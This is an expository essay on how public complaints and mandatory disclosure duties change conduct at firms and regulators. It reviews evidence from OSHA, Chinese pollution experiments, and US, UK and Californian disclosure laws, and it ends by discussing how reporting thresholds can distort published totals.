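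Customers, as well as workers, might respond to publicity about safety violations. Duke's Sanford School of Public Policy, where Johnson taught, describes a flavouring manufacturer that lost Starbucks as a customer a week after OSHA publicised its violations. It also quotes Johnson as saying that company lawyers told a former OSHA director their clients feared a press release more than a fine. These are anecdotes, but they show why a manager might worry about publicity even when the fine is small.

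### Complaining in public and in private

OSHA's press releases told people something new, but critics can often only complain about what is already on record. In *Does the Squeaky Wheel Get More Grease?*, Buntaine, Greenstone and colleagues (2024) tested whether such complaints can work in an experiment on 24,620 of China's most polluting plants. Automatic monitors measure these plants' emissions every hour, and the government publishes the readings. Local regulators could therefore see every breach, yet more than a third of the plants exceeded their emissions limits in 2019.

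Regulators explained to the researchers that local politicians, who influence regulators' careers, want economic growth and often expect them to go easy on important firms. The politicians also fear protests, which can end a career. Regulators therefore have reason to tolerate pollution until the public seems angry about it.

The researchers assigned the plants at random. One seventh were a control group that received no complaints from the volunteers. For five sevenths, a volunteer complained privately after a breach, by messaging the local regulator, using an official website or hotline, or telephoning the plant. For the remaining seventh, a volunteer posted the complaint on Weibo, a Chinese social media platform, and tagged the regulator's account. The public and private complaints used essentially the same wording. The volunteers filed 2,941 complaints between May and December 2020.

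In the control group, plants broke the limits on 0.94 percent of days. Private complaints reduced that rate by about 24 percent and public complaints by about 62 percent. Public complaints also lowered the average concentration of sulphur dioxide in plants' air emissions by 12.2 percent and chemical oxygen demand, a measure of water pollution, by 3.7 percent. Private complaints had no clear effect on either. Pollution fell much less than breaches did, partly because breaches were rare, so most of the pollution came from plants operating within the limits.

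A plant could have lowered its readings by tampering with the monitors, or offset cleaner emissions by releasing more gas or water. Buntaine and colleagues found no increase in missing data or suspiciously low readings, and no meaningful change in the volume released, so the plants do seem to have polluted less.

To find out why publicity helped, the researchers paid a promotion company to add likes and shares to half of the public posts. The promoted posts averaged about ten likes and ten shares, and the others averaged fewer than one of each. Regulators replied to 15.5 percent of the unpromoted posts, and the reply rate for promoted posts was about 6 percentage points higher. Their replies to promoted posts were also twice as long, and they were more than 60 percent more likely to document an inspection. The result shows that regulators responded to how many people seemed to be watching,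 even when the number was small. A real campaign would need real readers, since buying attention could discredit it if someone noticed.

Publicity may have worked by making regulators worry about their careers. Regulators close enough to the end of their five-year terms to be thinking about promotion responded more to public complaints, though the researchers consider this evidence only suggestive. Publicity did not work by embarrassing the plants in front of shoppers. Plants that made finished goods, which have more reason to worry about their public image, responded no more consistently than plants that made parts and materials. Publicity also did not lead to a wave of further complaints.

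The critics' real audience was therefore a government office that could issue fines. This makes the experiment less encouraging for critics where no regulator has that power, or where regulators don't fear public anger. Chinese law also protects and encourages such complaints, and the researchers, who were in daily contact with the organisation that helped file them, heard of no reprisals. Critics elsewhere can't always count on legal support or safety from reprisals.

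### Whether the harm moved elsewhere

Regulators have limited time, so complaints about some plants could pull inspectors away from plants in the control group. If that happened, the control plants might have polluted more, and the comparison would overstate the effect of the complaints.

Buntaine and colleagues designed their experiment to test whether inspectors were neglecting the control plants. They made 95 percent of plants eligible for complaints in 60 percent of cities, and 70 percent of plants in the rest. Neglected control plants should have done worse in the cities where more plants were eligible, but the control plants there did no worse. Among plants eligible for complaints, breaches were about 20 percent less common in those cities, and separate air-quality stations recorded 3.5 percent less sulphur dioxide there. Both results meet only a weak standard of evidence.

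The test could have missed shifts in regulators' effort because every city had complaints. If regulators had already shifted all the effort they could at 70 percent, going to 95 percent would have made no difference. The air-quality readings make this error less likely, since they cover everyone's pollution, but they also only compare cities with many complaints to cities with slightly fewer.

The researchers estimate that publicly complaining about every breach would prevent 51,000 of them a year. Each complaint took a volunteer less than five minutes on average, so this would take very little effort. But the estimate assumes that regulators would respond to every post as they did in the experiment. If thousands of posts appeared every week, regulators might stop treating each one as a sign of trouble.

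### Investors as critics

A critic can also address a company directly, in front of its shareholders. Chinese stock exchanges run online platforms where anyone can question a listed company, which then has to reply. Wong, Yu and colleagues ran a six-month experiment on these platforms (*Do firms respond to calls for environmental improvements made by retail investors?*, 2024, preliminary draft). When a randomly chosen company broke a pollution limit, the researchers posted a message asking it to fix the problem, as a retail investor might. For some companies, they also posted the complaint on the company's Weibo page. They asked other companies to explain in a later filing how they would fix the problem.

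The companies took the posts fairly seriously, and 36.4 percent gave specific details of the violation and their plans to prevent another. Among the plants that drew a request, the share breaking a limit on a given day fell from 16.2 percent in the four weeks before to 12.0 percent in the twelve weeks after. That is a drop of 4.2 percentage points, or about a quarter of the original rate, which the draft's summary wrongly gives as 4.2 percent. The summary's figure also does not account for a small decline in the control group. Relative to that group, the share fell by 3.0 points with the Weibo post, 2.6 with the simple request and 1.9 with the request for disclosure.

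These effects are smaller than those of public complaints to regulators, although the two experiments studied different firms in different years. Publicity also made less difference here, perhaps because the investor platforms were already public. The Weibo post mostly affected timing. In the first four weeks, breaches fell clearly only at companies that had also received a post, while the other groups improved later.

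State-owned companies responded only when the complaint also appeared on Weibo. Their managers may have little to fear from small shareholders but still worry, as the regulators did, about wider public anger. In the experiment with regulators, however, state-owned plants responded at least as much as private ones. The best audience for a complaint may therefore depend on who owns the company.

Investors may not want what the critic wants. The UCLA Anderson Review reports on a working paper by Henry Friedman, Kanyuan Huang and Kaiwen Wu about the questions investors ask on these Chinese platforms. The questions suggest that investors care more about companies that might profit from the move to cleaner energy. A polluter that reads the platform closely could conclude that most of its shareholders would not sell over a breach.

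In *The Demand, Supply, and Market Responses of Corporate ESG Actions*, He and Xiahou (2025) report an experiment covering every listed company in China, in which they raised concerns about environmental, social and governance (ESG) ratings with randomly chosen companies. Companies that received these concerns later performed better on ESG and published more ESG reports. In a registry entry for the experiment, He and Xiahou describe the companies' actions as mainly "value-driven, rather than values-driven". They think companies were signalling their quality to investors, much as they would with advertisements. If so, critics can influence a company without changing its values, but the company will probably do only what investors can see.

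Investors with larger stakes may be able to demand more. *The real effects of environmental activist investing* (Naaraayanan, Sachdeva and Sharma, 2026) found that firms targeted by activist investors cut the emissions from their production, and that the air near their plants became cleaner. The cuts came from spending more on pollution control and producing less waste at the source, rather than from closing plants or cutting production. The changes also hurt the firms' financial performance, so the firms probably would not have made them without the pressure. But activists choose their targets, so this evidence is weaker than evidence from a randomised experiment.

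### Choosing whom to name

Publicly naming a firm may improve conduct mostly at other firms, and there is less evidence that it changes the firm named. At later inspections, facilities that OSHA had fined just above its cutoff for press releases had 1.4 fewer violations than those fined just below it, which averaged about 2.5. This difference reflects the effect of crossing the cutoff rather than of a press release itself, because OSHA never publicised many of the facilities above it. When Johnson excluded inspections prompted by complaints, referrals or accidents, the difference shrank to 0.6 and could easily have been chance. The sample was small, so this doesn't show that publicity fails to change the facilities it names.

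Public criticism might fail because a firm that has already lost its good name may have few chances to show that it has improved, and therefore little reason to pay for the improvement. Its neighbours, by contrast, still have reputations to protect. A critic can give the named firm more reason to improve by returning later and reporting publicly whether it has changed.

A critic who wants to affect other firms should pick a target those firms will recognise as similar to themselves. The press releases affected firms in the same industry, mostly those nearby. OSHA also picked extreme cases, with a cutoff higher than 99 percent of fines. Johnson's slides suggest that naming only the worst offenders makes newspapers more likely to run the story. Ordinary firms might decide that such a story has nothing to do with them, but that doesn't seem to have happened here, since ordinary workplaces nearby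 improved a good deal.

In China, nearly all of the improvement came from plants that had broken the limits in the seven weeks before the experiment. Buntaine and colleagues think this may be only because these plants had more breaches to eliminate. Either way, a critic with limited time will achieve the most by complaining about habitual offenders.

How much an institution must give up to improve its conduct also matters. When the researchers joined inspections, they saw that almost all large plants already had the equipment they needed to meet the limits but switched it off from time to time to save energy. Once the plants switched it back on, many had emissions below 40 percent of the permitted concentration. So the complaints only had to outweigh the savings on energy. A critic who wants a company to delay its main product by six months is asking for much more, and shouldn't expect a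 few social media posts to have the same effect.

In both the OSHA and the Chinese studies, the criticised conduct was illegal and an official body had measured it, so nobody had to argue about whether a missing guardrail was wrong or whether the plant had exceeded its limit. A critic of lawful conduct has to persuade the audience both that the conduct is wrong and that it happened, and the company will usually dispute both. The critic should therefore look for something the institution has promised to do, and then for a measurement it can't easily deny.

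Sometimes it makes more sense to direct public criticism at someone other than the firm. The Weibo posts in the first Chinese experiment described a plant's breach but called on the local regulator to act. Private telephone calls to the plants worked about as well as private complaints to the regulator, and doing both added little. The posts were more effective because they let other people see that the regulator had received a complaint and might be ignoring it.

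Consumer campaigns, such as those of the 1990s against brands that used sweatshops, rely on customers instead. Customers can punish a company. Johnson notes that BP's sales and margins fell in the weeks after its 2010 oil spill, which killed 11 workers. But that was an extreme case, and many institutions sell nothing that the public could refuse to buy. The flavouring manufacturer's fate suggests that when a supplier has one well-known customer, such as Starbucks, a critic may get further by writing to that customer than by appealing to coffee drinkers in general.

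### What to ask for and how often

Critics should ask for the change they want. In the experiment by Wong and colleagues, the companies asked for disclosure increased their environmental disclosure the most and reduced their breaches the least. They also tended to reply in general terms, describing company-wide investments and broad strategies. Companies that received the social media complaint were more likely to discuss the particular breach and how they would prevent another. The differences in breaches are small, but the pattern makes sense, since a company that can satisfy a request with a written statement will often do only that. Naaraayanan and colleagues likewise found that firms respond to activists' specific demands.

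A precise demand to fix one fault doesn't seem to make a company neglect its other faults, at least when the same managers are responsible for all of them. Wong and colleagues looked for such neglect, and for companies moving the problem to another site, and found the opposite. The companies also reduced breaches at plants that the posts hadn't mentioned and breaches involving other pollutants. Workplaces near OSHA's targets likewise corrected faults that no press release had listed.

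Repeating a complaint is less useful than making it where more people can see it. Buntaine and colleagues found that several private complaints about a breach had no more effect than one. That comparison wasn't randomised, although it accounted for how serious the breach was. In half of the private Weibo messages, the volunteer threatened to go to higher officials if the regulator didn't resolve the matter. These threats made no measurable difference, and neither did threats to contact a newspaper, though some of those estimates are imprecise. Regulators may have doubted that a stranger would follow through.

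The effect of public complaints grew for about 20 weeks, as more plants broke a limit and found that somebody would complain, and then levelled off. When a plant kept breaking its limits, the volunteers waited until the following week to complain again, which gave the regulator time to act. One OSHA press release seems to have improved nearby workplaces for up to three years, although the estimates for separate periods are rough. A critic who can either send ten private letters this month or complain publicly once after each new breach should therefore complain publicly.

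## Writing a disclosure duty that changes practice

The volunteers in China could use readings the government already published. More often, the evidence a critic needs is in the institution's own files. A disclosure duty is one way to make that evidence public, although an old argument in economics implies that such duties are unnecessary.

### Why firms stay silent

Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version of the argument in 1981. It goes roughly as follows, with invented figures. Five firms sell products that well-informed buyers would value at 100, 80, 60, 40 and 20 dollars. Buyers can't tell the products apart, so they pay the average, 60 dollars, for any of them. The best firm can gain 40 dollars by proving its product's value, and the next best can gain 20. Once both have done so, buyers pay the three silent firms only 40 dollars, the average value of their products.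 The middle firm then gains by disclosing too, which lowers the price for silent firms to 30 dollars, so the firm whose product is worth 40 also discloses. Only the worst firm is left, and buyers can infer from its silence that its product is worth 20 dollars.

Economists call this unravelling. If it always happened, a disclosure law would only force firms to reveal what buyers had already guessed.

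But this process is easy to stop. Suppose that proving quality costs 25 dollars, perhaps for an outside laboratory. The best firm still discloses, since it nets 75 dollars instead of 60. So does the next best, which nets 55 dollars instead of 50, the average for the four remaining firms. The middle firm would net only 35 dollars by disclosing but gets 40 by staying quiet, so it stays quiet, and the two worse firms can do the same without being identified.

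The argument also holds only if buyers notice when a firm is silent and assume the worst. If they ignore a missing label, they will keep paying 60 dollars, and only the two best firms will have anything to gain by disclosing. Buyers also have to be sure that a silent firm has the information. But a firm that tested its product and disliked the result can pass for one that never tested, which gives every firm a reason not to test too thoroughly.

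The argument is even weaker when the harm falls on people other than the customer. A power company gets the same coal whether or not anyone was hurt digging it, so a mine gains little by advertising its safety record to a customer who won't pay extra for safety.

Voluntary carbon reporting in Britain seems to have stalled before disclosure was complete. Since 2013, listed companies have had to publish their greenhouse gas emissions. In *The impact of carbon disclosure mandates on emissions and financial operating performance*, Downar, Ernstberger and colleagues (2021) report that more than two-thirds of the companies they studied under this duty already took part in the Carbon Disclosure Project, a voluntary scheme with no binding reporting standards. They suggest that the law may have forced the remaining disclosure.

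### From publication to a changed decision

A law that requires firms to disclose information can't make anyone read it. Fung, Graham and Weil (2007) analysed eighteen disclosure policies in the United States and elsewhere in *Full Disclosure*. They concluded that such policies are frequently ineffective or even counterproductive, often because the information is incomplete, incomprehensible or irrelevant to its intended users.

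Fung and colleagues describe a chain reaction with two main parts. First, users have to notice the new information, understand it and act differently because of it. Then the discloser has to take the users' response into account in its own decisions. A later chapter, *Toward Collaborative Transparency*, calls this the "action cycle".

Suppose a law makes firms publish how long they tested each product, and one firm reports nine days. For the law to change how the firm tests, buyers have to see the figure, know whether nine days is short, and care enough to buy something else. The firm then has to realise that it lost those sales because of its testing and not its price. If each of these four steps independently has a 70 percent chance of happening, the chance that all four happen is 24 percent, so a disclosure duty can easily fail even when each step is likely.

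The person drafting the law can make each step more likely to succeed. Printing the industry average beside the nine-day figure would help buyers judge that figure, and putting the figure on the order page would help them see it.

In one of the most carefully measured successes of disclosure policy, Congress put the information in documents that few ordinary citizens open. That doesn't fit very well with the advice of Fung and colleagues that disclosure policies focus above all on the needs of ordinary citizens.

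### Repeating records that were already public

On 5 April 2010, a disaster at the Upper Big Branch mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners. Congress responded with Section 1503 of the Dodd-Frank Act, a financial reform law. The section required mine owners registered with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to include their safety records in their financial reports. The Mine Safety and Health Administration (MSHA), whose inspectors cite mines for violations, had been publishing those records on its website since 2000, typically within a day of an inspection. The financial reports therefore repeated information that was already public.

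Christensen, Floyd and colleagues (2016), in *The Real Effects of Mandatory Dissemination of Non-Financial Information through Financial Reports*, measured the effect of the repetition. Using data from 2002 to 2013, they compared 2,726 mines whose owners had to report with 23,533 mines whose owners did not, because they weren't registered with the SEC. The comparison accounted for lasting differences between mines and for anything that affected all mines in the same year.

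Relative to mines outside the disclosure duty, citations per inspection hour at covered mines fell by about 11 percent and serious injuries fell by 13 percent. Serious injuries were those that killed a miner, disabled him permanently or kept him off work for at least a week. Covered mines averaged about 1.45 of them per 200,000 hours of work, roughly what 100 full-time miners work in a year, so the decline amounts to about one serious injury avoided each year for every 500 miners.

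The duty also reduced productivity in coal mines, where the researchers could measure output. Tonnes dug per hour of work fell by 7.1 percent relative to mines outside the duty. The researchers assume that labour costs equal about an eighth of a coal mine's revenue, so the added cost was around 0.9 percent of revenue. (The paper's abstract mistakenly gives 0.9 percent as the fall in productivity.) The lost output also makes the safety figures more credible, because a mine that had merely learned to talk inspectors out of citations would have no reason to dig more slowly.

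Christensen and colleagues considered whether severe citations had fallen because of a change in the inspectors rather than the mines. Inspectors might have started recording severe violations as minor ones, knowing that companies had to disclose only severe citations in their financial reports. Minor citations should then have risen or at least held steady, but they also fell.

Public anger after the disaster could also have frightened large listed companies more than private owners, even without a disclosure duty. To check this, the researchers looked at 2006, when another mining disaster caused a similar surge in news coverage and a new safety law covered every mine. The two groups of mines responded alike that time. This makes public anger a less likely explanation, although one earlier episode can't rule it out.

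Repeating public information in financial reports could change conduct by drawing more attention to it. MSHA's website ranked 54,506th among American websites for traffic. It listed mines individually, often under a subsidiary's name, and outsiders had no ready list of which mines a listed company owned. The financial reports grouped the records under the company's own name, and the average company had about 24 mines. Senior executives also had to sign off on those records every quarter when they certified the reports.

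Investors seem to have noticed the disclosures. A company must now report an imminent danger order, which is more serious than an ordinary citation, to the SEC within four business days. Share prices hardly moved after MSHA posted such an order before the duty took effect, but fell by an average of 0.7 percent over five trading days once it had. When a company reported an order for the first time, its share price fell by about 2 percent over two days. Mutual funds also reduced their holdings in a company in quarters when it reported an order, and funds that promised socially responsible investment reduced them most.

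The evidence on share prices is statistically fairly weak, and 114 of the 151 companies never filed one of these reports, so they never suffered the share-price reaction. They may have improved safety to avoid that reaction, or because their executives paid more attention to a record they had to sign. The study can't show which explanation is right. The difference would matter to someone drafting a law, because a duty that works by making executives sign could succeed even if hardly anyone read the disclosures.

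The mine duty also departed from a normal rule of financial reporting that lets a company omit anything too small to affect an investor's decision. A mine owner has to report severe citations however small they are relative to the business. Otherwise, Berkshire Hathaway, an enormous conglomerate that owns several mines through an energy subsidiary, could probably have left its citations out.

### Adding up a company's emissions

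The British carbon duty worked similarly. A public register already listed the yearly emissions of each power plant, steel mill and other large site in the European Union's emissions trading system. From October 2013, companies incorporated in Britain and listed on a main stock exchange had to publish in their annual reports the total of their direct emissions and those from the electricity and heat they bought. They also had to report a ratio of emissions to some measure of activity, such as sales, so that a shrinking company couldn't present a fall in business as cleaner production.

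Downar and colleagues traced the sites in the register to their ultimate owners over the ten years around 2013. They compared sites anywhere in Europe owned by listed British companies with sites owned by listed companies from other European countries. Emissions at the British-owned sites fell by about 8 percent compared with the others. The drop was about 10 percent when emissions were measured relative to sales, and about 13 percent when measured relative to production costs.

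These figures are more trustworthy than most in this field because they come from the trading system's verified records, not from what companies chose to put in their annual reports. Companies with a more complicated structure, measured by number of sites, number of industries and share of emissions abroad, tended to cut emissions less. Such companies are probably harder for outsiders to scrutinize, though they may also be harder to manage.

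Downar and colleagues found no significant change in the companies' gross margins, whereas at the mines somebody clearly paid for the improvement. The companies may have found cheap ways to cut emissions or passed the cost on to customers. They may also have moved some of their dirtiest work to outside suppliers, a possibility the researchers mention. Outsourcing lowers a company's own emissions but not necessarily total emissions, so the benefit to the climate could be smaller than 8 percent. The same law introduced other environmental reporting, and the researchers can't rule out that this contributed to the reduction.

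Disclosure rules don't always need to require a company-wide total. Downar and colleagues describe 2019 work by Tomar on large American plants that had to report their emissions to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), although their owners didn't have to publish one. Emissions also fell there. A company total may matter most when the figures for individual sites are already public but nobody is looking at them.

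### Customers who can't go elsewhere

American drinking water is a useful test of whether disclosure can work without a market, because households can't switch water companies as easily as investors can sell their shares.

In 1996 Congress required every community water system to write an annual report on its water quality, including any violations of drinking water standards. The first reports covered 1998. Systems that served up to 500 people had to provide the report only on request, while larger ones had to publish it, for example in a local newspaper. Those with at least 10,000 customers had to mail it to them, and those with at least 100,000 also had to post it online.

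In an early study, *The impacts of the "right to know"*, Bennear and Olmstead (2008) examined 517 drinking water systems in Massachusetts from 1990 to 2003. They found that, among systems that had to mail their reports, the requirement reduced total violations by 30 to 44 percent and the more severe health violations by 40 to 57 percent.

Baker, Bennear and Olmstead (2022), in *Does Information Disclosure Reduce Drinking Water Violations in the United States?*, repeated the analysis with 46,900 water systems across the country. They matched each system above a size limit with a similar one below it and compared how health violations changed after 1998. Systems that had to publish their reports averaged 0.127 violations a year before the law. Their violations then fell slightly while those of the matched small systems rose slightly, so the two changes differed by 0.039 violations a year. After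 further adjustments, the estimated reduction was around 33 percent, and it lasted for at least the four years they could observe. Mailing the report or posting it online may have reduced violations a little further, but those results were less reliable. The large effect attributed to mailing in Massachusetts may therefore have come more from publication than from mailing.

Water operators could have reduced the violations customers notice most while increasing others. Chlorine and other disinfectants kill the microbes that make people ill within days, but they also leave by-products that may cause cancer years later. Customers worry more about the microbes, so an operator could make its report look better to them by adding more disinfectant. Baker and colleagues found no sign nationwide that operators did this.

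It's less clear why the reports worked. Almost all of these systems are local monopolies, half are publicly owned, and most of the private ones are non-profit. Even if every household started drinking bottled water, a system would lose only about 3 percent of its sales. Baker and colleagues also doubt that customers applied political pressure, because systems responded about equally whatever their area's income, racial make-up or politics. They think the most likely explanation is that measuring and reporting led operators to improve their processes.

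The problem with that explanation is that every system had to compile a report, including the small ones in the control group. If compiling it taught operators something, those at the small systems should have learned it too. The larger systems also had to publish, so the 33 percent looks more like the effect of publishing. Larger systems may have had more staff to act on what they learned. But an operator who knows that last year's violations will appear in the local paper might also fix them before anybody complains. The evidence against political pressure isn't strong enough to rule this out, because it relied on county-wide figures, which may be a poor guide to the customers of a small system.

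The records also have gaps. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, estimated that states correctly reported only 76 percent of health violations to the EPA. Gaps unrelated to the duty would mostly make the result less precise, but if states became more reluctant to record violations that would appear in print, the gaps would exaggerate the improvement. The Transparency Policy Project, a research group on disclosure, notes that GAO's 2011 assessment was less optimistic than the Massachusetts study, and that the reports had improved little over the years in scope, quality or use, despite expert advice. A water report might change an operator's conduct even if customers never find it very useful.

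### Asking a company how it checks its suppliers

The disclosure rules for mines, carbon and water required companies to report outcomes, but other laws require them to report procedures. The California Transparency in Supply Chains Act, for example, makes companies disclose what they do to address human rights abuses, such as slavery, among their suppliers. This could fail to change practice, since a company could describe an impressive procedure and keep buying from the same suppliers.

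But Guoman She found in *The Real Effects of Mandatory Nonfinancial Disclosure* that companies covered by the law increased their checks on suppliers and that the suppliers' human rights performance improved. The effects were stronger where companies faced more pressure from campaign groups and from shareholders who cared about social issues. HKU Business School's summary of the research, *Power to the Stakeholders*, adds that companies improved even without government pressure or the threat of a legal penalty.

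These results fit the chain that Fung and colleagues describe better than the water results do. A campaign group knows which companies it wants to examine, and can compare a company's account of its checks with what the group hears from the factories. A law that requires companies to disclose their procedures probably depends heavily on such readers, because the statements give an ordinary shopper very little to act on. Where nobody is equipped to test the statements, a legislature that copied the California law might get companies to publish them without changing their practices.

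### When the company doesn't know the answer

The Dodd-Frank Act also contained a disclosure duty about suppliers, which has gone much less well. Armed groups in the eastern Democratic Republic of the Congo (DRC) had been making money from tin, tungsten, tantalum and gold, partly by taxing miners. Section 1502 required the SEC to make companies report on their use of these "conflict minerals". Congress hoped to pressure the groups to stop fighting by cutting off some of their revenue.

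Under the SEC's rule, a company whose products need any of the four metals must first make a reasonable inquiry into which country the metals came from. If it has reason to believe they may have come from the DRC or a neighbouring country, it must investigate further and file a longer report on their source and how they reached the company. Companies made their first filings in 2014.

Many companies still can't say where their minerals came from. GAO's *Conflict Minerals* (2024) examined a random sample of 100 of the 1,017 filings from 2023. An estimated 63 percent of companies reached a preliminary conclusion about the source of their minerals. Among those that went on to the fuller investigation, an estimated 62 percent reported that they couldn't determine it. A mine owner knows how many citations inspectors have issued, but an electronics company may be many transactions away from a mine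 in North Kivu, and smugglers try hard to hide what happened in between.

GAO also tested whether the rule had reduced violence. It compared the territories of eastern DRC that the rule was most likely to affect with others nearby, using data from July 2004 to December 2022 and controlling for mineral prices, earlier violence and rainfall. It found no evidence that violence had decreased, but it did find that violence had spread in some of the affected territories, particularly around small, informal gold mines. Gold is easier to carry and harder to trace than the other three metals, so armed groups have increasingly fought over it.

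The raw figures look far worse, with battles involving armed groups in eastern DRC rising from 282 in 2015 to 1,237 in 2022. Much of this increase had little to do with disclosure, since the Rwandan military was backing the M23 rebel group and other foreign forces had joined in. GAO therefore needed a comparison, but its comparison has a weakness. It counted territories as affected partly because the Congolese president had banned mining there from September 2010 to March 2011, just after Congress passed the act, so the ban may have caused some of the spread of violence. The SEC disagreed with some of the findings and raised concerns about the methods, and GAO made adjustments that it says didn't materially change the results.

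GAO's conclusion agrees with earlier research. GAO cites a 2023 study by Jeffrey Bloem, who found that the act roughly doubled the probability of conflict in the DRC through 2016. Bloem also found signs that tin, tungsten and tantalum mines employed fewer people. He suggests that miners who lost their income had more reason to join an armed group.

The rule changed some companies' practice. Experts and people in the industry told GAO that companies had got better at tracing and reporting where their minerals came from. Others apparently stopped buying from the region. A Rwandan mining minister told Congress in 2015 that the market was becoming "Africa-free" rather than "conflict-free". He had an obvious interest in saying so, but a company that can't find out what it has to disclose has good reason to leave, because leaving ends its association with the harm even though it does nothing to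 reduce it.

GAO noted in 2016 that the minerals pass through a limited number of smelters and refineries, which it called "choke points". A smelter receives the ore, so it's much closer to the minerals' source than a company that buys a finished circuit board. A duty that relied on well-audited smelters might therefore produce better information. The existing rule already lets companies use audits of smelters, and GAO recommended that the Department of Commerce assess the accuracy of audits under the rule. The department hadn't done so by February 2023.

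The courts and the SEC's staff have also weakened the rule. In 2014 an appeals court held that forcing a company to say that its products had "not been found to be 'DRC conflict free'" violated its freedom of speech. Companies no longer have to use that label, the plainest one a buyer could have read, and they need an outside audit only if they choose to call a product conflict free. In 2017 the SEC's staff said they wouldn't recommend enforcement against companies that left out the fuller investigation. Skadden's *Conflict Minerals Disclosures Due June 1, 2026* (2026), a law firm's note to its clients, says this relief remains in place, although companies must still inquire into the country of origin and file the short report.

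The rule may not last much longer. A bill to repeal it, the U.S. House of Representatives' *119 HR 7085 RH* (2026), reached the House calendar in March. In June two leaders of the House Financial Services Committee (2026) urged the President to end the duty, or at least revise or waive it. In their letter they cite an estimate that companies had spent 709 million dollars and six million staff hours trying to comply. The letter is advocacy and omits the better tracing that GAO also reported. Still, few people will defend a duty that is expensive for companies and has produced few visible results.

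Researchers judged the California law by the conduct of companies' suppliers but judged the conflict-minerals rule by whether a war had become less violent, so the contrast doesn't show that one law worked and the other didn't. The violence could continue even if the rule changed how companies behaved, because armed groups have other sources of money and other reasons to fight. GAO might have called the rule a modest success if it had looked only at how carefully companies check their suppliers, and a study of forced labour across whole countries might have found no effect from the California law.

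### Comparing the designs

The table sets out the five duties. The penalty column includes penalties for the underlying conduct as well as for failing to disclose it, since either can affect what a company does.

| Duty | What companies disclose | Main audience | Who checks it | Penalty | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mine safety, US | Outcome: citations, proposed fines, deaths | Investors | Government inspectors issue the citations | Fines or closure for violations | Citations down 11%, injuries down 13% |
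| Carbon emissions, UK | Outcome: tonnes emitted | Investors and other readers of annual reports | Trading system verifies direct emissions at large European sites | None under this duty for high emissions | Emissions down about 8% |
| Drinking water, US | Outcome: violations and contaminant levels | Customers | States report violations to the EPA, with gaps | Failing to issue a report is itself a violation | Health violations down about 33% |
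| Supply chains, California | Procedure: checks on suppliers | Campaign groups, shareholders, customers | Mainly outsiders who compare statements with conduct | Companies improved without the threat of one | More checks, better conduct by suppliers |
| Conflict minerals, US | Procedure, and the minerals' origin if known | Investors, consumers | Outside audit only for "conflict free" claims | Staff don't recommend enforcing the fuller investigation | Better tracing, no fall in violence |

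The comparison is good evidence that where information appears can matter even when the information isn't new. Two studies with control groups found that conduct improved after companies had to gather scattered public records under their own names. A legislature should therefore look at what regulators already collect before it creates a new form. Moving a figure from an obscure website to a document that the chief executive has to sign may cost very little.

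It also seems important that the company knows the facts it must disclose and can act on them. Mines, factories and water systems can repair their own equipment. The conflict-minerals rule required companies to report on people they had never met, and the easiest way to improve their reports was to buy elsewhere.

All three duties with a measured percentage effect covered outcomes that someone other than the company had at least partly recorded or checked. The table doesn't establish that a duty should always require disclosure of outcomes rather than procedures. Outcomes are easier to count, so researchers are more likely to study them and produce a percentage. The two duties about procedures also dealt with suppliers abroad, whose conduct is harder for any law to change, and companies still improved under the California law.

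The table also cannot show how large a penalty needs to be, or whether investors are a better audience than customers, because the five duties differ in almost every column. Mine inspectors, for example, could already fine a company or shut it down, so nobody knows whether the same disclosure would have worked without them.

Christensen, Hail and Leuz, whose review of sustainability reporting covers far more than these five cases, are cautious for similar reasons. They stress that a reporting rule's effect depends on companies' incentives and the institutions around them, so a rule that works in one country may not work in another. They write that predicting a mandate's consequences is "fraught with uncertainty" and call parts of their own analysis speculative. They also leave open whether the conduct a duty encourages does more good than harm. For the mines, answering that would mean weighing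 fewer injuries against less coal per hour, which can't be done from a disclosure study alone.

A legislature that wanted to stop firms from rushing their tests could still borrow a good deal. It could require each firm to report the number of days testers had with the finished product, the number of serious defects they found before release, and the number customers found afterwards. This would be a stronger duty than requiring firms to describe their approach to testing. Every firm would report these figures in the same form and under the parent company's name, even when the amounts were too small to matter to its finances. Whoever set the release date would have to sign the report, and an inspector could check it against the testers' own records. The defect counts would need particular care, since a firm can keep them low by not looking for defects.

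Cost would matter here, as it did for the Chinese plants. A firm that expects to lose a tenth of its sales by launching late may well publish an embarrassing number and still rush the launch.

Researchers could measure the effects of these duties because each law left out some organizations that could be used for comparison. Private owners didn't have to report their mines' records to the SEC, French and German companies didn't have to follow the British carbon rule, and small water systems could wait for a customer to ask. A legislature can create such a comparison deliberately by starting with the larger firms or with a group chosen by lottery. Where there are too few firms for that, it can collect the figures confidentially for a few years before anyone publishes them, so that there is at least a record of what the firms did before the figures became public.

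## Telling changed conduct from changed reporting

The mine and carbon studies used inspectors' citations and verified emissions, which the companies couldn't easily adjust. People evaluating a disclosure requirement often have only the figures reported under it. Those figures can improve without anyone lying, even if conduct stays the same or gets worse. A firm can drop below the size at which it must report, turn away cases that would worsen its results, or move the harm to a site that doesn't report. It can also adopt a policy and not follow it. Inspectors can become more generous.

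### Falling below the reporting threshold

As GAO explained to Congress in 2007, a 1986 law requires certain American facilities that use toxic chemicals to report their releases to the EPA, which publishes them in the Toxics Release Inventory. Small users are exempt. According to CEI's *Toxics Release Inventory*, a free-market group's critique of the programme, a firm must report if it has at least ten employees and makes or processes more than 25,000 pounds of a listed chemical in a year. The threshold is 10,000 pounds if it uses the chemical in another way, for example as a solvent for cleaning machinery.

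Suppose a plant cleans its machines with 10,500 pounds of a listed solvent one year and 9,900 pounds the next. Its use has fallen by about 6 percent. But it no longer has to report, and anyone who reads the missing report as a zero will think its releases have fallen by 100 percent. (If the plant were processing the chemical into a product, the 25,000-pound threshold would apply, and it wouldn't have had to report in either year.)

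The error carries over into the total when the reports are added up. Suppose ten such plants each release 2,000 pounds of solvent into the air, and two of them make the small cut just described. If their releases fall in proportion to their use, the true total drops by about 230 pounds, or 1 percent. The published total drops from 20,000 pounds to 16,000, or 20 percent. A bad year for sales would have the same effect, so the two plants may not have been thinking about the threshold.

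Bennear (2008) points out in *What do we really know?* that academics, regulators, campaign groups and the public all use such reports to assess environmental performance. She used Massachusetts data to estimate how reporting thresholds affect the conclusions they can validly draw.

An analyst can check for this by separating the plants that reported in both years from those that stopped. In the example, releases didn't change at the eight plants that kept reporting, so the entire published fall came from the two that stopped. The analyst can then give a range for the true fall, from zero if those two plants released as much as before to 20 percent if they released nothing. If a regulator also has records of chemical purchases, a cluster of plants buying just under 10,000 pounds would suggest that some managers were trying to stay below the reporting threshold.

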